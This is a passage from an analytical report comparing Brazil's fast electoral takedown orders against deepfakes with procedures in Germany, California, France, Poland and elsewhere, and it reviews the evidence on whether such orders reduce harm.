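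In both cases, the mistake was partly an error of reasoning, and a second set of judges did not correct it. A judge can ask whether a statement is fact or opinion in an afternoon, but it is easy to skip that question when the law mentions only "untrue information". The Brazilian order against predictions "without concrete basis" about a future Flávio Bolsonaro government has the same weakness. The European rulings do not bind Brazil, but they are useful examples of the mistakes judges make when they hurry.

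### Germany: no secret injunctions

German judges in press cases used to grant injunctions after hearing only one side. A person who objected to an article would apply to a court, often in Hamburg or Cologne. The judge might telephone the applicant's lawyer to suggest better wording, and the publisher would first learn of the case when it received the order.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in two decisions of 30 September 2018 that both sides must have equal procedural chances, even in an urgent case. The urgency of press disputes can justify skipping an oral hearing, but it does not justify deciding without the publisher's knowledge. If the judge gives one side advice, the judge must promptly tell the other.

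The court found a way to hear the publisher that takes almost no time. In Germany an applicant normally sends the publisher a warning letter before going to court. The judge can decide immediately if the letter makes the same demands and arguments as the later application, the applicant files without delay, and the judge sees the publisher's reply. For example, if a politician writes to a newspaper at 10 a.m. and demands an answer by 5 p.m., the politician's lawyer can file the letter and the answer together that evening. If the lawyer adds a new argument, the judge has to ask the newspaper about it, but an email or a telephone call with a short deadline can be enough.

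The Constitutional Court had to repeat the rule several times in the following years because lower courts kept breaking it. Judges were used to working without a right to be heard, which evidently made it hard to enforce.

These disputes concerned journalism by known publishers, not anonymous deepfakes. The German method would have worked for most of the authors named in Brazil's order of 21 October, because Lula's lawyers could easily have reached Flávio Bolsonaro and three federal deputies. It would not work for a profile with no name or address. A judge could still send the complaint to the account through the platform and wait an hour or two, which would give the owner of a genuine recording a chance to object.

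### California's laws in court

California passed two laws on election deepfakes in September 2024, after Governor Gavin Newsom said that a video by Christopher Kohls "should be illegal". Kohls had used an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice to make her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire", and had labelled the video a parody. AB 2839 let people sue those who posted deceptive election content, and AB 2655 imposed duties on large platforms.

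Kohls sued within minutes of the signing of AB 2839, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers. Fifteen days later Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked most of the law. This procedure was also fast, but it protected speakers from the law before anyone punished them under it.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently struck down AB 2839 on 29 August 2025. Judge Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling reason to regulate them. But the First Amendment requires a state that restricts political speech because of its content to use the least restrictive means available, and he found that California had not done so. The law let almost any recipient of a deepfake sue, including for damages, even if nobody had suffered actual harm.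 It also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination.

Brazil's rules would avoid some of these objections, because ordinary voters cannot file complaints and the deepfake ban applies whether the content helps or harms a candidate. The rules would probably still fail in an American court. Mendez ruled that California could not simply require labels on parody. He wrote that the compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke", according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

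Clear definitions also proved hard to write. AB 2839 covered media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record", which is very close to the realism test that Brazil's electoral court adopted a year later. Yet California's lawyers would not tell the judge whether Kohls's video met the California definition, according to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). As a party, X had good reason to stress this, but the judge also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

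Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive. California could ban demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote, or allow lawsuits only by candidates who had suffered actual harm. He also pointed to fact-checking and to X's Community Notes, in which users add context to posts. The ban would cover a fake notice that changes the date of an election, and a similar law could perhaps cover a forged withdrawal like Lospennato's. Community Notes are a less convincing remedy for a fake posted at 11 p.m. the night before a vote.

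AB 2655 resembled the Brazilian system more closely. As X Corp. described it, during the 120 days before an election a large platform had to answer a report about a deepfake within 36 hours and remove covered content within 72. The platform also had to find and remove "substantially similar" copies of content it had already taken down. A candidate who disagreed with the platform's answer could sue, and courts had to give the case priority, but the law provided no way to sue over a wrongful removal.

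In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez struck down this law from the bench on 5 August 2025, according to the docket published by Pollard (2025). He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act and did not rule on free speech. This federal statute shields platforms from liability for what users post and overrides conflicting state laws. In Brazil, Article 19 gave platforms a weaker version of that shield until the Supreme Court changed it.

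California appealed in September 2025, and both sides filed briefs in early 2026. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reported that X, Rumble and others had asked the appeals court to keep the block on AB 2655. The appeal seems to concern only that law, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

Judges elsewhere have mostly agreed with Mendez about free speech. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), and in September another ruled for a political committee accused of breaking Montana's law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). But Minnesota's ban stayed in place for a procedural reason. A state legislator had waited 16 months before asking the court to suspend it, which undercut her claim of urgency (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota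 Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

### Safeguards that fit into a few days

The most useful foreign safeguard for Brazil is a quick appeal to different judges. If Lula's campaign had filed its complaint on 21 October 2026 under Polish rules, the first court would have ruled by the 22nd, the politicians could have appealed by the 23rd, and other judges would have decided by the 24th, the day before the run-off. On the French timetable, judges would have decided an immediate appeal by the 25th. Under Brazil's ordinary deadlines, the full court might not have ruled until the 29th.

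A presidential case in Brazil already starts at the top electoral court, so an appeal would need a different panel, perhaps three members who had not signed the order. Setting up such a panel is mostly a question of staffing. It would help less if the appeal judges shared the first judge's view of what counts as a lie, as the Polish cases show.

Brazilian courts could also hear the author before ruling more often than they do. Germany's rule depends on a known opponent who can answer within hours, and politicians, parties and newspapers nearly always can. A Brazilian judge could give them two or three hours to respond, even in the last week before a vote. The Argentine approach is easier to defend for an anonymous fake that appears the night before a vote, if the falsehood is obvious and the order lists the exact posts.

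France's requirement of manifest falsehood takes no extra time either, and may save some, because a judge can dismiss a doubtful case without resolving it. The drawback is that some harmful fakes stay online. A cloned voice confessing to a bribe may not be manifestly false, and the judge would have to leave it up unless the candidate could quickly produce good evidence. Brazil could adopt the manifest-falsehood test without the French condition about artificial spread, which is the part least suited to deepfakes.

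German law also requires an applicant who obtains an urgent injunction to compensate the other side if the injunction later proves to have been unjustified from the start, even if the applicant acted in good faith. Compensation cannot restore the last four days of a campaign, but the risk of having to pay it should discourage weak applications. Applying this rule to elections would need care, since a rich party could treat the payment as an expense, while a small party might not dare to complain about content that really is fake.

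The table compares the procedures. California's is the one in AB 2655, which the court blocked.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Time limit | Who is heard before the order | Scope | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, electoral takedown | Candidates, parties, federations, coalitions, prosecutors | Judge can rule at once; platform normally gets at least 24 hours, but got three on 21 October 2026 | Usually only the complainant | Listed posts, plus substantially equivalent copies | Full court may confirm; author can appeal only after the judge's final decision |
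| India, personality-rights suit | The person copied | Judge sets the pace; platforms have three hours to obey | Complainant, sometimes platforms | Listed addresses, often later uploads too | Defendant can ask to lift the order or appeal; next hearing may be months away |
| Buenos Aires, 2025 order | A party alliance | Order within hours; X reportedly had two hours to obey | Apparently only the complainant | Posts listed in the complaint | No time for an appeal before the vote |
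| France, 2018 law | Prosecutors, candidates, parties, anyone with an interest | 48 hours for the judge | Both sides | Manifestly false claims spread deliberately, massively and artificially | Appeal decided within 48 hours |
| Poland, Electoral Code | Candidates, election committees | 24 hours for the court | Both sides, if they attend | Untrue information in campaign material | 24 hours to appeal, 24 hours to decide |
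| Germany, press injunction | The person affected | No fixed limit | Both sides, at least in writing | Specified statements | Publisher can demand a hearing, then appeal |
| California, AB 2655 (blocked) | Anyone in California could report; candidates, officials and public prosecutors could sue | Platform had 36 hours to answer and 72 to remove | No hearing for the author before removal | Reported deepfakes, plus substantially similar copies | Priority for suits demanding removal; no remedy in the law for wrongful removal |

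## What is known about whether fast orders work

People who say that fast orders work may mean that judges decide quickly, that platforms obey, that fewer people see the content, or that the election is fairer. A judge can order a fake video removed within an hour, but the platform may ignore the order or obey it after most of the likely audience has watched. Early removal may not affect the election either, since the video might never have changed a vote. There is some evidence on how quickly courts decide and whether platforms obey, but very little on the effects on audiences and votes.

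### A record caseload

The most quoted figures measure none of these outcomes. *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026* (Spagnuolo, 2026), an analysis by the news outlet Núcleo published by Agência Pública, counted 9,571 cases on disinformation and irregular digital advertising in the electoral courts by 1 October 2026, up from about 3,400 in the same period of 2022. Their share of all electoral cases rose from 4.1% to 11.4%. These percentages imply that the total number of cases barely changed, from about 83,000 in 2022 to 84,000 in 2026.

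A larger caseload could mean that fast orders work, since campaigns that see their rivals win them have a reason to file their own complaints. It could also mean that the orders deter nobody, or that the new rules of March 2026 gave lawyers more to complain about. If the orders deterred everyone, there would be hardly any cases. The count covers cases rather than orders or removals, and most of the cases concern irregular online advertising, including paid promotion. It does not show how many involved AI.

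The presidential race also set a record, with 804 cases about technology by 21 October, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026), compared with 325 in 2022 and 388 in 2018. The number fell between 2018 and 2022, although Peduzzi reported that Moraes saw a steep rise in political violence on social media over the same period. The number of cases is evidently a poor guide to how much harmful content is online.

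It is also unclear what the 804 cases cover, because Sputnik Brasil's *Disputa entre Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro leva TSE a recorde de ações* (2026) gives the same number for all the cases the court had received. According to the article, the two campaigns met at the court after the first round and agreed to withdraw their pre-campaign suits and their first-round requests for a right of reply. Such an agreement reduces the number of open cases but does not remove any posts.

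### How soon judges decide

The courts' deadlines are public, but there seem to be no published figures on how long judges took to issue removal orders in 2024 or 2026. News reports cover the most striking orders, which are weak evidence about ordinary complaints in small towns.

The best available count of AI cases comes from Caballero, Ammon and colleagues (2024) in *Construindo Consensos*. They searched for regional court rulings that were issued after the 2024 AI rules and used the word "deepfake". By 19 September they had found 57, one of them sealed. Most were appeals, so the study describes the second stage of a case rather than the first order.

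Of the 57 rulings, 51 concerned content from before the official campaign began on 16 August. Only two concerned content from the campaign, although it had been running for almost five weeks. Perhaps few people appealed, or the databases were slow to add new rulings. The researchers had found inconsistencies in the electoral court's own database and also used a second one. But if the appeals themselves were slow, a local judge's order was effectively final for much of the campaign.

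In 14 of the 57 rulings, the regional courts held that the content was not electoral and so fell outside their authority. If a local judge had already removed such a post, it had been offline for some time before its author won.

### Whether platforms obey

On 21 October 2026, 18 of 20 posts were still online after a three-hour deadline, and the court later fined Meta for late and incomplete compliance with its orders on equal treatment. Both cases made the news because something had gone wrong, so they do not show how often platforms disobey orders. The count of 18 also does not show whether the posts came down an hour later or stayed up until the vote.

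The electoral court has better data from an alert system that lets the public report false content. According to the court's *Relatório de Ações e Resultados Eleições 2024*, the system received 5,250 alerts between 4 June and 27 October 2024. Staff closed 1,972 that lacked basic information or fell outside the programme, sent 1,287 to regional courts and sent 2,127 to platforms. These add up to more than 5,250, so some alerts presumably went to more than one place.

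An alert is not a court order, and a platform may lawfully leave the post up. The number of alerts therefore measures the court's activity. The system had fields where each platform recorded what it had done about an alert and its reasons, and court staff checked whether the platform had taken the step it reported. The court could use these records to calculate how often platforms removed reported posts, how often they refused and why, but the report's chapter on results gives only the number of referrals.

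### Whether fewer people see the content

The number of views an order prevents depends on when people watch. Suppose a fake video would eventually get 100,000 views, half of them in the first 12 hours, half of the remainder in the next 12, and so on. The victim's campaign complains after 24 hours, the judge takes 12 hours to decide, and the platform removes the video 3 hours later. By then it has had about 89,500 views, so the order prevents about 10,500.

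If the platform took 24 hours instead of 3 to remove the video, the order would prevent about 3,100 views. If the campaign had complained as soon as the video appeared, and the judge and platform had each taken the same time as before, the order would have prevented about 42,000. Real videos do not gain views this regularly, and some become popular late. Still, noticing a fake a day earlier can matter more than shortening the platform's deadline, and statistics that start from the complaint would leave out the time before it.

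Copies of removed content reduce the effect of an order further. Moraes had good reason to worry about them in 2022, but we cannot tell from his argument how many copies survive or how many people watch them. Researchers could measure this by taking a digital fingerprint of each removed file and searching for matches every day, although users can evade a simple fingerprint by editing the clip.

Many copies may also be in private messages, where outsiders cannot count them. Most of the alerts the court sent to platforms in 2024 went to WhatsApp, and 22 of the rulings Caballero and colleagues studied dealt with messaging apps. Electoral judges have limited power there. TSE's *Informativo de Jurisprudência* (2026) reports that a unanimous decision in June 2026 cleared two voters of a fine for attacking a mayoral candidate in Várzea Grande, in the state of Mato Grosso. The regional court had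 held that a message in a private group, even a fairly large one, is not by itself electoral propaganda. This protects private conversation, but it also lets a clip removed from Instagram keep circulating in groups that no order will reach.

### Where users went when Brazil blocked X

Blocking a whole service moves at least some of its users elsewhere. Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles X, gained many users when Brazil suspended X in August 2024. *A Blue Start* (2025), a study of the network's structure, records a jump at that time in new accounts, new follows and new "starter packs" (lists of accounts for newcomers to follow). *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) describes a mass migration of Brazilian users.

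These findings do not show how many of the newcomers stayed after X returned, or whether they shared the kind of content that had led to the dispute. Nigeria's experience suggests that many would have gone back. The Nigerian government blocked Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022, and some users joined Koo, an Indian network. According to *How Language, Culture, and Geography shape Online Dialogue* (2024), most soon left Koo, while Nigerians used VPNs to bypass the block.

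People who lose their own accounts may behave differently from people who lose a whole service. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studied users of Gettr, a network popular with the American right, and compared those whom Twitter had banned with similar users who kept their Twitter accounts. The banned users were more active on Gettr and more likely to stay. Twitter banned them under its own rules, not a court order, but someone whose account a judge suspends has the same reason to build an audience elsewhere.

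A fake's audience on Gettr would probably be smaller and more like-minded, since users had few political opponents there. Moving a fake to such a network would be a partial success for a court worried about undecided voters. But these results apply to orders suspending accounts, not to the more common orders against single posts, whose authors can keep using the same platform.

### What observers found on TikTok in 2024

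The benefit of removing deepfakes also depends on how many harmful ones there are. In *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, Santano reports on an attempt to find out during the 2024 municipal elections. Observers from Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, which Santano coordinates, expected AI to be used mostly for humour or satire and only rarely for deception.

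From 4 September to 28 October, observers collected short TikTok videos by searching the app for terms such as "deepfakes" together with "elections", following 975 accounts of candidates, influencers and media outlets, and working with another project monitoring AI. They then used TrueMedia, a free detection tool, to estimate whether each video was synthetic. The final sample contained only 20 suspected videos. Most were humorous or satirical, and the observers judged that none had a wide enough impact to affect a race.

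The study is modest evidence that deceptive deepfakes did not overwhelm the 2024 elections. Santano concludes that it also confirms the court's rules were initially effective. That does not follow, because the observers had no comparable election without the rules. Fakes may have been rare because the rules deterred people, because the tools were still awkward to use, or because few local races seemed worth the trouble.

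The search method also favoured harmless videos. A search for "deepfakes" will mostly find clips whose makers or viewers openly describe them as AI, and people who want to deceive voters will avoid the word. Santano acknowledges that no automatic way of collecting AI content existed and that people had to select some of it by hand. The observers chose TikTok partly because Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024.

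Even a random sample of 20 videos would have been too small. If 14% of all AI videos were harmful, about one such sample in twenty would contain no harmful ones.

Dividing videos into humour and deception also misses some harms. Several videos in the sample suggested a romance between Tabata Amaral and Pablo Marçal, two candidates for mayor of São Paulo. The videos were plainly satirical, but Santano notes that they might count as political violence against women, which is a crime under the Electoral Code.

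### Whether the election is fairer

Silva, Bueno and Reis (2026), in *Desinformação eleitoral no Brasil*, mapped the false claims checked by Fato ou Boato, the electoral court's fact-checking page, during the 2022 and 2024 elections. They found that the story of electoral fraud persisted even though the court had used its strongest powers against it, which suggests that removing posts does not end a belief. But the story might have spread further without the orders, and a list of checked claims partly reflects what the checkers chose to examine.

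The effect of fast orders on the result of a presidential race is almost impossible to measure, because nobody can observe the same election without them. The electoral court's inspector-general has admitted 12 suits over alleged abuse of power in the 2026 race, but Meio News reported that lawyers close to the campaigns expected judgments nearer to the 2030 elections. Those judgments will decide whether candidates broke the law and how gravely, and will not estimate how many votes a video changed.

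A fair election also requires judges to treat the parties alike. In a dissertation held by the University of Brasília, Azevedo examined the targets, parties, content and grounds for calling something a deepfake in 101 rulings by regional courts on the 2024 elections. This kind of analysis can show who appears in the cases, but testing for bias also requires examining the complaints that judges refused and measuring how strong each complaint was.

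Suppose one party files 100 complaints and wins 60, while its rival files 40 and wins 16. The first party obtains nearly four times as many removals, and its success rate is 60% compared with 40%. Judges may have favoured it, its lawyers may have filed only strong complaints, or its opponents may have posted worse fakes. Equal success rates would not show that judges were fair either, because one party's complaints could have been stronger.

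Researchers could test whether judges were harsher on one side than election lawyers would be. They could give the lawyers written descriptions of the disputed posts, with the candidates' names swapped in half of them, ask how the law applies, and compare the answers with the judges' rulings. The descriptions would have to leave out details that reveal who the candidates are, which is hard in a presidential race.

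### The comparison a sound study would need

Comparing posts that judges removed with posts they left online after a complaint would be misleading on its own, because judges probably remove the worst posts, and campaigns complain most about posts that are spreading fast.

The way courts assign cases could solve much of the problem. The three auxiliary judges share complaints about the presidential race equally, and regional courts have auxiliary judges of their own. Where a court assigns complaints by lot, it is random whether a post goes to a strict or a lenient judge.

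Suppose that, in otherwise similar sets of complaints, a strict judge orders removal in 70% of cases and a lenient one in 40%. For every 100 complaints, 30 posts come down only because they were assigned to the strict judge. If posts sent to the strict judge later get an average of 50,000 views each, including views of copies, and those sent to the lenient judge get 65,000, the difference is 15,000 views per complaint. Dividing that by 0.3 gives an estimate of 50,000 views prevented by each additional order. The estimate applies only to borderline posts, on which the two judges would disagree, but those are also the posts whose removal is most open to dispute.

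Three judges are too few for a reliable estimate, so researchers would have to combine data from many regional courts. They would also have to exclude related complaints that a court sends to the same judge without a new draw.

Municipal elections could help measure effects on votes, because more than 5,500 towns vote on the same day. Researchers could compare towns where a fake came down early with towns where a similar one stayed up. But deepfake cases may be too rare for this. Azevedo's 101 rulings are spread across the whole country and concern different kinds of fakes in towns of very different sizes.

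The table lists the main data that such studies would need.

| Data | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Times of the complaint, the order and the notice to the platform | Electoral courts, in their digital case files |
| Judge, parties, and complaints refused or withdrawn | Electoral courts |
| Platforms' responses to the court's alerts, with reasons | Electoral court, in its alert system |
| Exact times of posting and removal | Platforms; courts only when someone files proof |
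| Views by the hour, before and after the order | Platforms |
| Public copies and their views | Platforms; outside researchers in part |
| Whether the removal was correct | Courts, if the case reached a final ruling; otherwise independent reviewers |

The courts therefore already have most of the data they need to measure how quickly they act, and they could publish it without naming private users. But they have been slow to publish even material that is less sensitive. In September 2024, Caballero and colleagues found the electoral court's public repository of removal decisions empty, although the court's report on that year's elections lists it as available. Even when filled, the repository leaves out most of the urgent orders and refusals, which single judges issue.

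Audience data will have to come from the companies. Their December reports to the court may supply some, but TSE's *Portaria nº 463 de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) adjusts the required detail to each provider's size, reach and potential impact. This spares small companies a heavy burden, but the reports will probably be least detailed for the smaller services to which suspended users may move.
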